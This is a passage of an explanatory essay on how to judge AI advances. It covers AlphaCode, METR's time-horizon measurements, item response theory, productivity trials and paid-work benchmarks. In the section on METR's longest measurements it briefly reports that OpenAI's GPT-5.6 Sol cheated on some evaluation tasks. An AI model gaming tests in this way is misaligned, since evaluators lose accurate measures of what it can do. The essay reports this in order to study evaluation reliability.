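# How to Judge Whether an AI Advance Is Impressive

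## What is being judged, and four ways to judge it

Judging an AI advance means deciding how much progress a new result represents, and the field has no agreed way to do this. People who accept the same facts about a system still reach different verdicts, often because they apply different tests. For example, two computer scientists closely read the paper about AlphaCode, a program-writing system that the London laboratory DeepMind announced in February 2022. They agreed on nearly everything in the paper but emphasized quite different things when they wrote about it publicly.

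### AlphaCode and two of its readers

AlphaCode writes programs for programming contests. Contestants typically receive five to ten problems in ordinary English and have about three hours to solve as many as they can. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests, and wrong submissions bring penalties. In "Backspace", a problem of medium difficulty, the program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. The solution is short once one sees that the program should work backwards from the end of both strings.

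*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains how the system solves contest problems. The DeepMind team trained language models on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode generates a large number of candidate programs, a million in some tests. It runs each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement and discards those that give the wrong output. It then groups the remaining programs into clusters and picks at most ten to submit.

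The team measures this with *n*@*k*, the percentage of problems solved when the system may generate *k* programs and submit *n* of them. With ten submissions, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of problems that were newer than anything in its training data. Earlier systems had solved about 1 to 5% of problems in older sets. In simulated runs of ten contests on Codeforces, a popular competition site, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants. Li and colleagues added that people who enter such contests are a self-selected group of programmers.

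In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Scott Aaronson called AlphaCode "absolutely astounding" after spending an evening working through the paper's example problems. One problem presented a system of linear equations as a story about singers. The textbook method for solving such a system takes time proportional to the cube of its size, but AlphaCode found a shortcut that takes time proportional to the size itself. Aaronson then listed the objections, which were the million candidates, the tens of thousands of training problems, the two thirds of problems left unsolved, and the artificial setting in which every task comes with a complete description and worked examples. He told readers to forget these objections. Compared with the AI of his student days, 20 to 25 years earlier, he wrote, "a dog is now holding meaningful conversations in English", and people were complaining about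 its grammar.

Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, also called the achievement astonishing and described the programs as intricate and clever. He worried about a press headline that put AlphaCode level with an average human programmer, which DeepMind had never claimed. DeepMind (2022) claimed an estimated rank within the top 54% of contest participants, who are a different population from programmers in general. Davis also thought the method had a good deal in common with monkeys typing Hamlet, because AlphaCode, though remarkably well trained, still had to generate a great many programs to find a correct one.

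Davis reasoned that if the number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length, and a 20-line program takes a million, then a 200-line program, a normal assignment for a second-year student, might take $(10^6)^{10} = 10^{60}$. He said that only an experiment could settle this. He also pointed out that the filter needs the sample inputs and outputs. Without them, he estimated, the success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, while human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work.

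Aaronson and Davis agree on almost all the facts. Aaronson even added the exponential worry to his own post after a colleague raised it, and likened AlphaCode to an early quantum computer whose signal fades with every extra instruction. But he judges AlphaCode against the machines of the 1990s, while Davis judges it against the working programmer of the headline. Both comparisons are fair, and a reader who read only one of the pieces would get a lopsided idea of what had happened.

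### Competitive programming since 2022

OpenAI's systems improved quickly at programming contests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students. A year later, OpenAI's entry beat all but five of 330 contestants. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, including one that no human team solved.

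In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, which it also sponsored. In the algorithm division it scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the organisers chose a problem for the other division that was meant to favour humans, but OpenAI still won.

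A smaller result from the same summer is more relevant to Davis's argument. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gave the IOI 2026 problems to a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models before the problems were public. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the top human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

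The general version of their method generates up to 200 candidates in each of up to five rounds, or at most a thousand per problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related system that solved ten of the twelve problems from the ICPC 2025 World Finals, also with up to a thousand candidates each. AlphaCode generated up to a thousand times as many candidates per problem.

So the number of samples needed did not grow enormously as the problems got harder. The comparison somewhat favors the newer systems, because their models reason at length before writing a program, so each candidate can take far more computation than one of AlphaCode's. Davis may also have been right about AlphaCode's own sampling method, which is what he was describing, but his extrapolation was wrong about the direction of the field.

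Repeated attempts still raise scores. The larger of the two general models that Ficek and colleagues trained scores 304 of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems with one program per problem. After five rounds of submitting programs, reading the partial scores and trying again, it scores 502.

### Four criteria

People usually argue for or against an AI result on one of four grounds. *Difficulty* is how hard the task is for people or for earlier machines, and a task can be much harder for one than for the other. *Usefulness* is the practical value of the result or the system to someone today. *Skill* is the system's own competence, as distinct from luck, mass trial and error, memorised answers or human help. *Future usefulness* is the value of what the result leads to, through its method, its successors or the knowledge it adds. These categories are a way of sorting arguments and are not an established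 standard.

The Backspace problem shows how each of the four can change a verdict on its own, even when AlphaCode's solution, about 25 lines of code, stays the same. If every beginner got Backspace right and programs had been solving it for years, the result would be trivial. If it were still hard, but a software company had been stuck on it and could use the answer tomorrow, the solution would be worth money rather than just a contest curiosity. If someone found the finished program in AlphaCode's training data, the credit would go to whoever first wrote it. (Li and colleagues checked for this kind of copying and found that AlphaCode does not copy sections of code from its training data.) Finally, the verdict would depend on whether the method turned out, five years later, to be a dead end or the basis of every later system.

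Davis's comment is mostly about skill. Aaronson's post is about difficulty until the end, where he turns to future usefulness and says he feels confident that programming will look different from now on.

Neither of them claims that AlphaCode was of much use in 2022, and it wasn't. Late that year, *Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on what code generation means for teaching, noted that outsiders could not use the system, through an API or otherwise. A professional developer who commented on Aaronson's post said that his usual struggle was finding out which problem the customer wanted solved, whereas a contest states the problem. Aaronson agreed, and thought that this part of the job would probably be harder for AI. The gap between contests and professional work remains, and Understanding AI's account of the 2026 clean sweep notes that human programmers are not yet obsolete.

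There is now some evidence about AlphaCode's future usefulness. Ficek and colleagues name its large-scale sampling and clustering among the ingredients of their own procedure. A reader in 2022 could have guessed that later work would use these methods, but could not have checked.

### The output, the system and the research

People who seem to disagree about criteria are sometimes judging different things. With AlphaCode, they could be judging at least three things: a program it wrote, the system itself, or the research that produced the system.

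A notation from Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, helps to keep the first two apart. Write $R(\pi, \mu)$ for the score of a system $\pi$ on a task $\mu$. A single output, such as the neat solution to the singers problem, is one observation of $R$. A claim about the system is a claim about its expected score across a whole set of tasks $M$:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

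Here $p(\mu)$ is the probability, or weight, of each task, and the result depends heavily on who chooses it. Hernández-Orallo notes that when the builders pick the tasks, the choice can favour what their system does well so much that the supposed average is really a best case. Li and colleagues guarded against this by testing on contest problems newer than all the training data, so 34.2% is a sound estimate for contest problems. The headline about average programmers applied the same score to a different $M$, the everyday work of programmers, for which nobody had measured anything.

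Judging the research is a separate matter. Hernández-Orallo says that AI evaluations often assess the researchers more than the machine. He gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, where one can say that the research team defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

A similar distinction applies to AlphaCode. Its candidate generator is fairly standard learned technology, but people wrote the code that filters and selects the candidates. Davis thought this was relevant to a claim about research, that machine learning without human assistance is enough for AI, but he did not hold it against the system. The research also made a contribution that does not depend on how well AlphaCode scored. In existing problem sets, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong, and the team built and released a new set that cut the figure to 4%.

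### Why AI has no agreed standard

Part of the trouble comes from how the field defines itself. Hernández-Orallo compares two famous definitions. John McCarthy called AI the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky called it the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy's definition implies testing the machine's abilities, whereas under Minsky's it is enough to check that the task got done. Most evaluation has followed Minsky, so a machine can succeed at the task without showing any intelligence. This is one source of the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

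David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI and worked in the field in the 1980s, offers a broader explanation. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay published on his site Meaningness several years before AlphaCode, he argues that AI has always borrowed its standards from six other fields, and that those standards have no common measure. For example, an engineer who improves a widget and a scientist who asks why it works are both doing AI, but neither one's success counts for much by the other's standards.

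Chapman also thinks the field can't become more orderly by choosing one parent discipline. AI applies poorly understood methods to poorly defined problems such as translation, which has no optimal answer. Once researchers have defined a problem and understood the method, the work becomes ordinary engineering and people stop calling it AI. He may overstate how unusual AI is, since architects also answer to engineers, clients and critics at once. But his account explains why arguments in AI recur with each new system and why better data rarely ends them.

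His six fields map onto the four criteria only roughly.

| Field | What counts as progress, according to Chapman | Nearest criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | New truths, broader explanations, interesting questions | Future usefulness, in part |
| Engineering | Practical value within limits of cost, safety and reliability | Usefulness |
| Mathematics | Proofs that are interesting and explain something | Future usefulness, in part |
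| Philosophy | Convincing arguments about what minds are and do | Skill |
| Design | Things that work and delight, and understanding gained by building them | Usefulness, present and future |
| Spectacle | Drama, excitement, a push to act | Difficulty, as an audience perceives it |

Two things stand out. Difficulty, probably the most common reason for being impressed by a machine, has no proper home among the six. Its nearest relative is spectacle, where Chapman sees the greatest risk of people fooling themselves. (SHRDLU, a language program of 1970 whose author later decided that its understanding had been merely apparent, is his main exhibit.)

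The other, more serious misfit is that none of the four criteria covers explanation and understanding, which are part of science, mathematics and design on Chapman's list. He complains that AI papers commonly report only what percentage a type of system got right on a task. He doesn't count such a result as scientific progress until someone has isolated its cause by systematically varying the program and the task.

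Li and colleagues did some of this work by testing the contribution of individual components and the effect of changing the problem descriptions. But a month later, Davis noticed that every problem he had looked at used the same layout, with the number of test cases on the first line of the input. Nobody could say whether a different layout would break the system.

Explanation doesn't fit entirely under future usefulness, because some of the knowledge it provides never becomes useful. Chapman's generation spent decades on theories of how knowledge and reasoning work, and when researchers finally tested those theories rigorously, nearly all of them turned out to be false. That discovery didn't improve any machine, but a scientist would still count it as progress.

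Explanation also helps in judging skill, because someone who knows how a system reaches its answers can predict which other tasks it will and won't manage.

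## Judging by difficulty

When people call a machine's achievement impressive, they usually mean that the task was hard. Difficulty has several advantages as a test. People can establish how hard a task is before any machine tries it, as they do at a programming contest, where hundreds of contestants struggle with problems chosen by the organisers. A pass is also hard to fake, because hidden tests show whether a program works, whereas a company can call a mediocre product useful or promise that its method will lead somewhere. (If the answers were in the training data, a pass is weaker evidence of the system's skill, but the task is just as hard.) Difficulty also lets people compare results that have nothing else in common, such as a repaired physics simulation and a faster trading program. Finally, people can judge difficulty immediately, while usefulness can take months to show and future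 usefulness can take years.

### Three ways to measure difficulty

The most familiar way to judge a task's difficulty is to watch people attempt it, and either count how many succeed or time them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did both in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It had professionals in software, machine learning and security attempt a large set of tasks. On the longer ones, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

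How hard a task is for humans depends on which humans do it, so a claim that a task takes a person an hour is incomplete unless it says what kind of person. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

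Another method is to compare a result with what earlier machines could do. AlphaCode's score, for example, was impressive because earlier systems had solved so few contest problems. But a low starting score can be partly artificial. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of two well-known benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, filtered their problems against the best language models of the time, which biases any comparison with people. One can also count the years a problem stayed open. Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out each cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s. However, a problem can also stay open because few people worked on it.

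The remaining method uses nothing but a table of who solved what. It comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI systems playing video games. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system solves a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

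Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the task separates systems just above that difficulty from systems just below it.

Suppose two tasks have the same difficulty, $b = 2$, and a weaker system has $\theta = 1$ while a stronger one has $\theta = 3$.

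| Task | Weaker system succeeds | Stronger system succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low discrimination ($a = 0.5$) | 38% | 62% |
| High discrimination ($a = 2$) | 12% | 88% |

Suppose a new system appears and, as far as anyone knows, is equally likely to have either of these abilities. If it solves the low-discrimination task, the probability that it is the stronger kind rises from 50% to 62%. If it solves the high-discrimination task instead, the probability rises to 88%. Success on the high-discrimination task is therefore much better evidence, even though the tasks are equally hard. The possibility of guessing weakens that evidence. If the high-discrimination task were multiple choice with four options, a system that could only guess would still get it right a quarter of the time, and the 88% would fall to 73%.

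Nobody knows the systems' abilities or the tasks' difficulties at the start. The standard procedure begins with a rough guess at each system's ability, such as its number of correct answers, and uses it to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination. It then uses those estimates to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Sometimes weaker systems solve a task more often than stronger ones, which gives it negative discrimination and is a good reason to re-examine it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that all these numbers depend on which systems and tasks are in the table. A task's statistical difficulty can therefore change when someone adds a new generation of systems.

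### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put AI progress on a scale of difficulty. It combines human timing with the curve from item response theory. Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks and established how long each takes a person, mostly by timing people and in 21 cases by estimating. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, using a threshold meant to represent human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

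$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each model. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The formula is nearly the same as the one above, with $\log h$ as ability and $\log t$ as difficulty. But here the difficulty is set in advance by timing humans, and the steepness $\beta$ is fitted for each model instead of each task.

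GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The two hours is also the time for a person new to the project, such as a freelancer.

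#### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

People who want to rely on a model care more about the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Setting $p = 0.8$ in the formula gives

$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with $\beta = 0.6$ it is about a tenth. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a March analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in that analysis imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

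A shallow curve like this means that the time a task takes a person doesn't capture much of what makes it hard for a model. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate mostly describes a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and trying again won't help much with the ones it can't.

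Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. The formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a task that takes a person a minute, but models do occasionally fail such tasks, and the only way to fit those failures is to make the whole curve shallower. METR tested the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better.

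Statisticians still disagree about the 80% figures. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory to let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. It distinguished the chance of solving a task of typical difficulty for its length from the chance of solving a random task of that length, which is lower because hard tasks lower the average. Using the second definition, it put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the second definition, since its curve uses every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis's author admitted misdescribing METR's method but still thought that little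 can be learned about 80% horizons from the available data. That seems right, since two careful models of much the same data disagree so widely.

#### Why METR distrusts its longest measurements

Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were estimated at eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. None is longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate drops, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. By February, METR (2026) reported that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated.

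A handful of tasks can then change the result a lot. Without the tasks METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

The June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an additional problem because the model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

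The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are too easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individuals, shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

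However, the choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In METR (2026), a list of the measure's limitations from January, Kwa says that he has no idea whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. A lead of that size in a press release is too small to distinguish from noise.

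### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

All of this assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. The best-known objection comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and we do it badly, so it seems harder than it is.

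Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, replies that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks in general, but AI researchers discuss only the interesting ones. They leave out the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring an image's brightness, and they rarely mention tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people will seem easy for computers, and vice versa. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning programs of the kind Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. The paradox also failed to predict the breakthrough in computer vision around 2012, although the main ideas behind the breakthrough already existed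 when Moravec was writing.

Narayanan's argument counts against the claim that the two kinds of difficulty are inversely related, but it is weaker against Erdil's more modest claim that they are at best weakly correlated. METR's data provide some evidence against Erdil's claim, because the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates among its software tasks. But those tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and it is unsurprising that an eight-hour project is harder than a three-second question.

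The relationship between human time and AI difficulty is much weaker over a shorter range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who treats equal steps on METR's chart as equal progress will overrate the first increase and underrate the second.

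It weakens again when the subject changes. METR found that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. OpenAI found no correlation on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, between how much a job paid and whether a model could do it. Pay should rise with the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

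### What people infer from a hard success

When a system does something hard, people usually expect it to manage easier things, and perhaps other hard things too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that this inference fails for AI. When a person talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can conclude that they have an intuitive grasp of the objects they describe. They could recognise the same structure in a new setting, or say what would happen if one property changed. A language model can produce the same sentences without being able to do any of this, because it arrived at them differently. So a vague sense that a system is "impressive" doesn't justify inferring one ability from another.

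Benson-Tilsen adds that companies trained the models of 2024 on short, clear tasks with measurable results, which are also the tasks that observers find easiest to check. The training therefore focused on the kind of evidence people use to decide whether to be impressed. Kwa, discussing METR's own work, similarly says that it is hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, because anything a computer can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such material.

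In an experiment by the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, participants predicted how an AI would do on standardised mathematics questions, and assumed that questions hard for people would be hard for the AI. They expected an AI that failed an easy question to fail harder ones, and one that solved a hard question to solve easier ones. The AI's performance in this experiment had no correlation with human difficulty, though the same reasoning would be sensible about a student. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, users lost more trust after those that looked less like what a person might have said.

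Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the same habit on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question that someone or something had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether it would get another question right. The 19,000 responses, across 79 subjects, were regular enough for a program to predict. The team then worked out which questions people would give to each language model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose for them. People see a strong model answer some questions well, then trust it on others that it gets wrong.

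Better models are not necessarily dependable on easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT series, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The models did better on items that people find easier, so human difficulty was somewhat useful as a guide. But even the largest models were not reliably correct at any level of difficulty, including the lowest. They also declined to answer less often than earlier models, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

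These findings conflict less than they seem to. Human difficulty predicts a model's success well over a wide enough range of tasks, but Fithian's flat stretch suggests that it can predict very little within a narrow band, and the exam questions Dreyfuss and Raux used cover only such a band. The models in the three experiments are now old, but the mismatch persists. Opus 4.6, which led METR's ranking in March 2026, still failed enough very easy tasks to distort its curve.

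Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call a system *general* if it succeeds consistently on tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. A pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on very large numbers. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because someone who saw it multiply two eight-digit even numbers would reasonably but wrongly expect it to multiply 3 by 5.

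### The case that AI abilities rise together

Defenders of difficulty can reasonably reply that AI systems have improved on many kinds of task at once. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' successes across tasks, so models tend to fail the same tasks. Difficulty for machines is therefore a real property of the tasks, even where it differs from difficulty for people. METR also found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though at different absolute levels. If these findings hold, success on a task that every earlier model failed is decent evidence that the new model is better overall.

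This only partly answers Benson-Tilsen. Companies improve their models at coding, mathematics and much else in the same release, so scores can rise together without one ability producing another. If so, the correlation reflects how companies train models, and it is a safe guide only for the kinds of task that the training covers. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are weighted towards those tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the charts suggest.

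METR has begun to test tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, some of the models' other abilities were still improving exponentially.

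## Judging by present usefulness

METR's staff had no use for any of the evaluations that AI models had designed, so they dismissed them. Most customers judge AI the same way, and don't much care how hard a task is as long as they can rely on the result. The best argument for judging AI by its usefulness is that real-world use exposes weaknesses nobody thought to test for.

Hospitals discovered a flaw in a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old patient records, that is a strong clue that a patient had sepsis, but a warning is useful only before the doctor prescribes them. A larger or harder test built from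 the same records would have had the same flaw.

### Capability, reliability and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that includes the sepsis story, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for judging AI by what happens when people use it. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and they distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: *invention* produces new methods, such as language models; *innovation* turns the methods into products; and *adoption* is the decision to use a product. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of a language model, then an AI code editor, then individuals who create simple apps with it.

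According to the essay, much of the hype about AI comes from people treating benchmarks, which measure methods, as measures of products. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling memorised knowledge, which language models do best. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to test because it takes judgement and has no single correct answer.

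According to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that "normal" AI could still change a great deal, in ways nobody can foresee exactly. Their claim is mostly about how fast that change will happen.

One reason they expect slow progress is what they call the capability-reliability gap. A system may be capable of a task, in the sense that it often succeeds, without succeeding often enough for anyone to leave it alone. The gap widens when a job has many steps. Suppose an AI agent has to complete ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and ruins the job with a single mistake. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing the job is

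$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The agent fails four jobs in ten, even though it looks excellent on any single step. To finish 95% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

Real agents can do better than this simplified picture suggests. If the agent notices 80% of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps, its success rate rises to 98.8% per step and 89% per job. Mistakes may also cluster. If the agent failed every step in 5% of jobs and none in the others, it would finish 95% of jobs with its original success rate per step. GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others, which suggests that clustering is common. But clustering helps users only if they can tell in advance which jobs will fail.

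Developers have started to report reliability directly. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it gets each of them right four times out of five. Both the five-attempt score and the average score matter to someone who asks once and doesn't check the answer.

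### Productivity trials

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. METR came close to this with programmers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers and outside experts had expected it to speed up the work.

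Random assignment is the great strength of this design. Developers often save AI for tasks that suit it, so simply comparing their AI-assisted work with the rest would mix up the effect of the tool with the choice of task. However, a trial measures the effect only for its participants, the tools they use and the tasks they submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant said that newer models already needed vastly less guidance, and that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

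METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR also considers the data unreliable.

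The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the results will show no benefit from AI.

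METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), produced speedup estimates from 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its author chose some assumptions that favoured large speedups to see how much the missing tasks might matter, and did not offer any of the estimates as a best guess.

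Even an accurate measurement of time would miss part of the value. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks with it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR also surveys people about speed and value separately. Surveys are cheap, but METR (2026) warns in one from May that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

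### Tests of paid work

METR's trials measure how much AI helps a person, whereas the Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures whether AI can do a whole job by itself (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and settled on 240 projects. Each has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. The projects include floor plans, advertising videos, 3D models and data analysis. On average, they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

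An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges compare their work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects where the judges decide that the AI's version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

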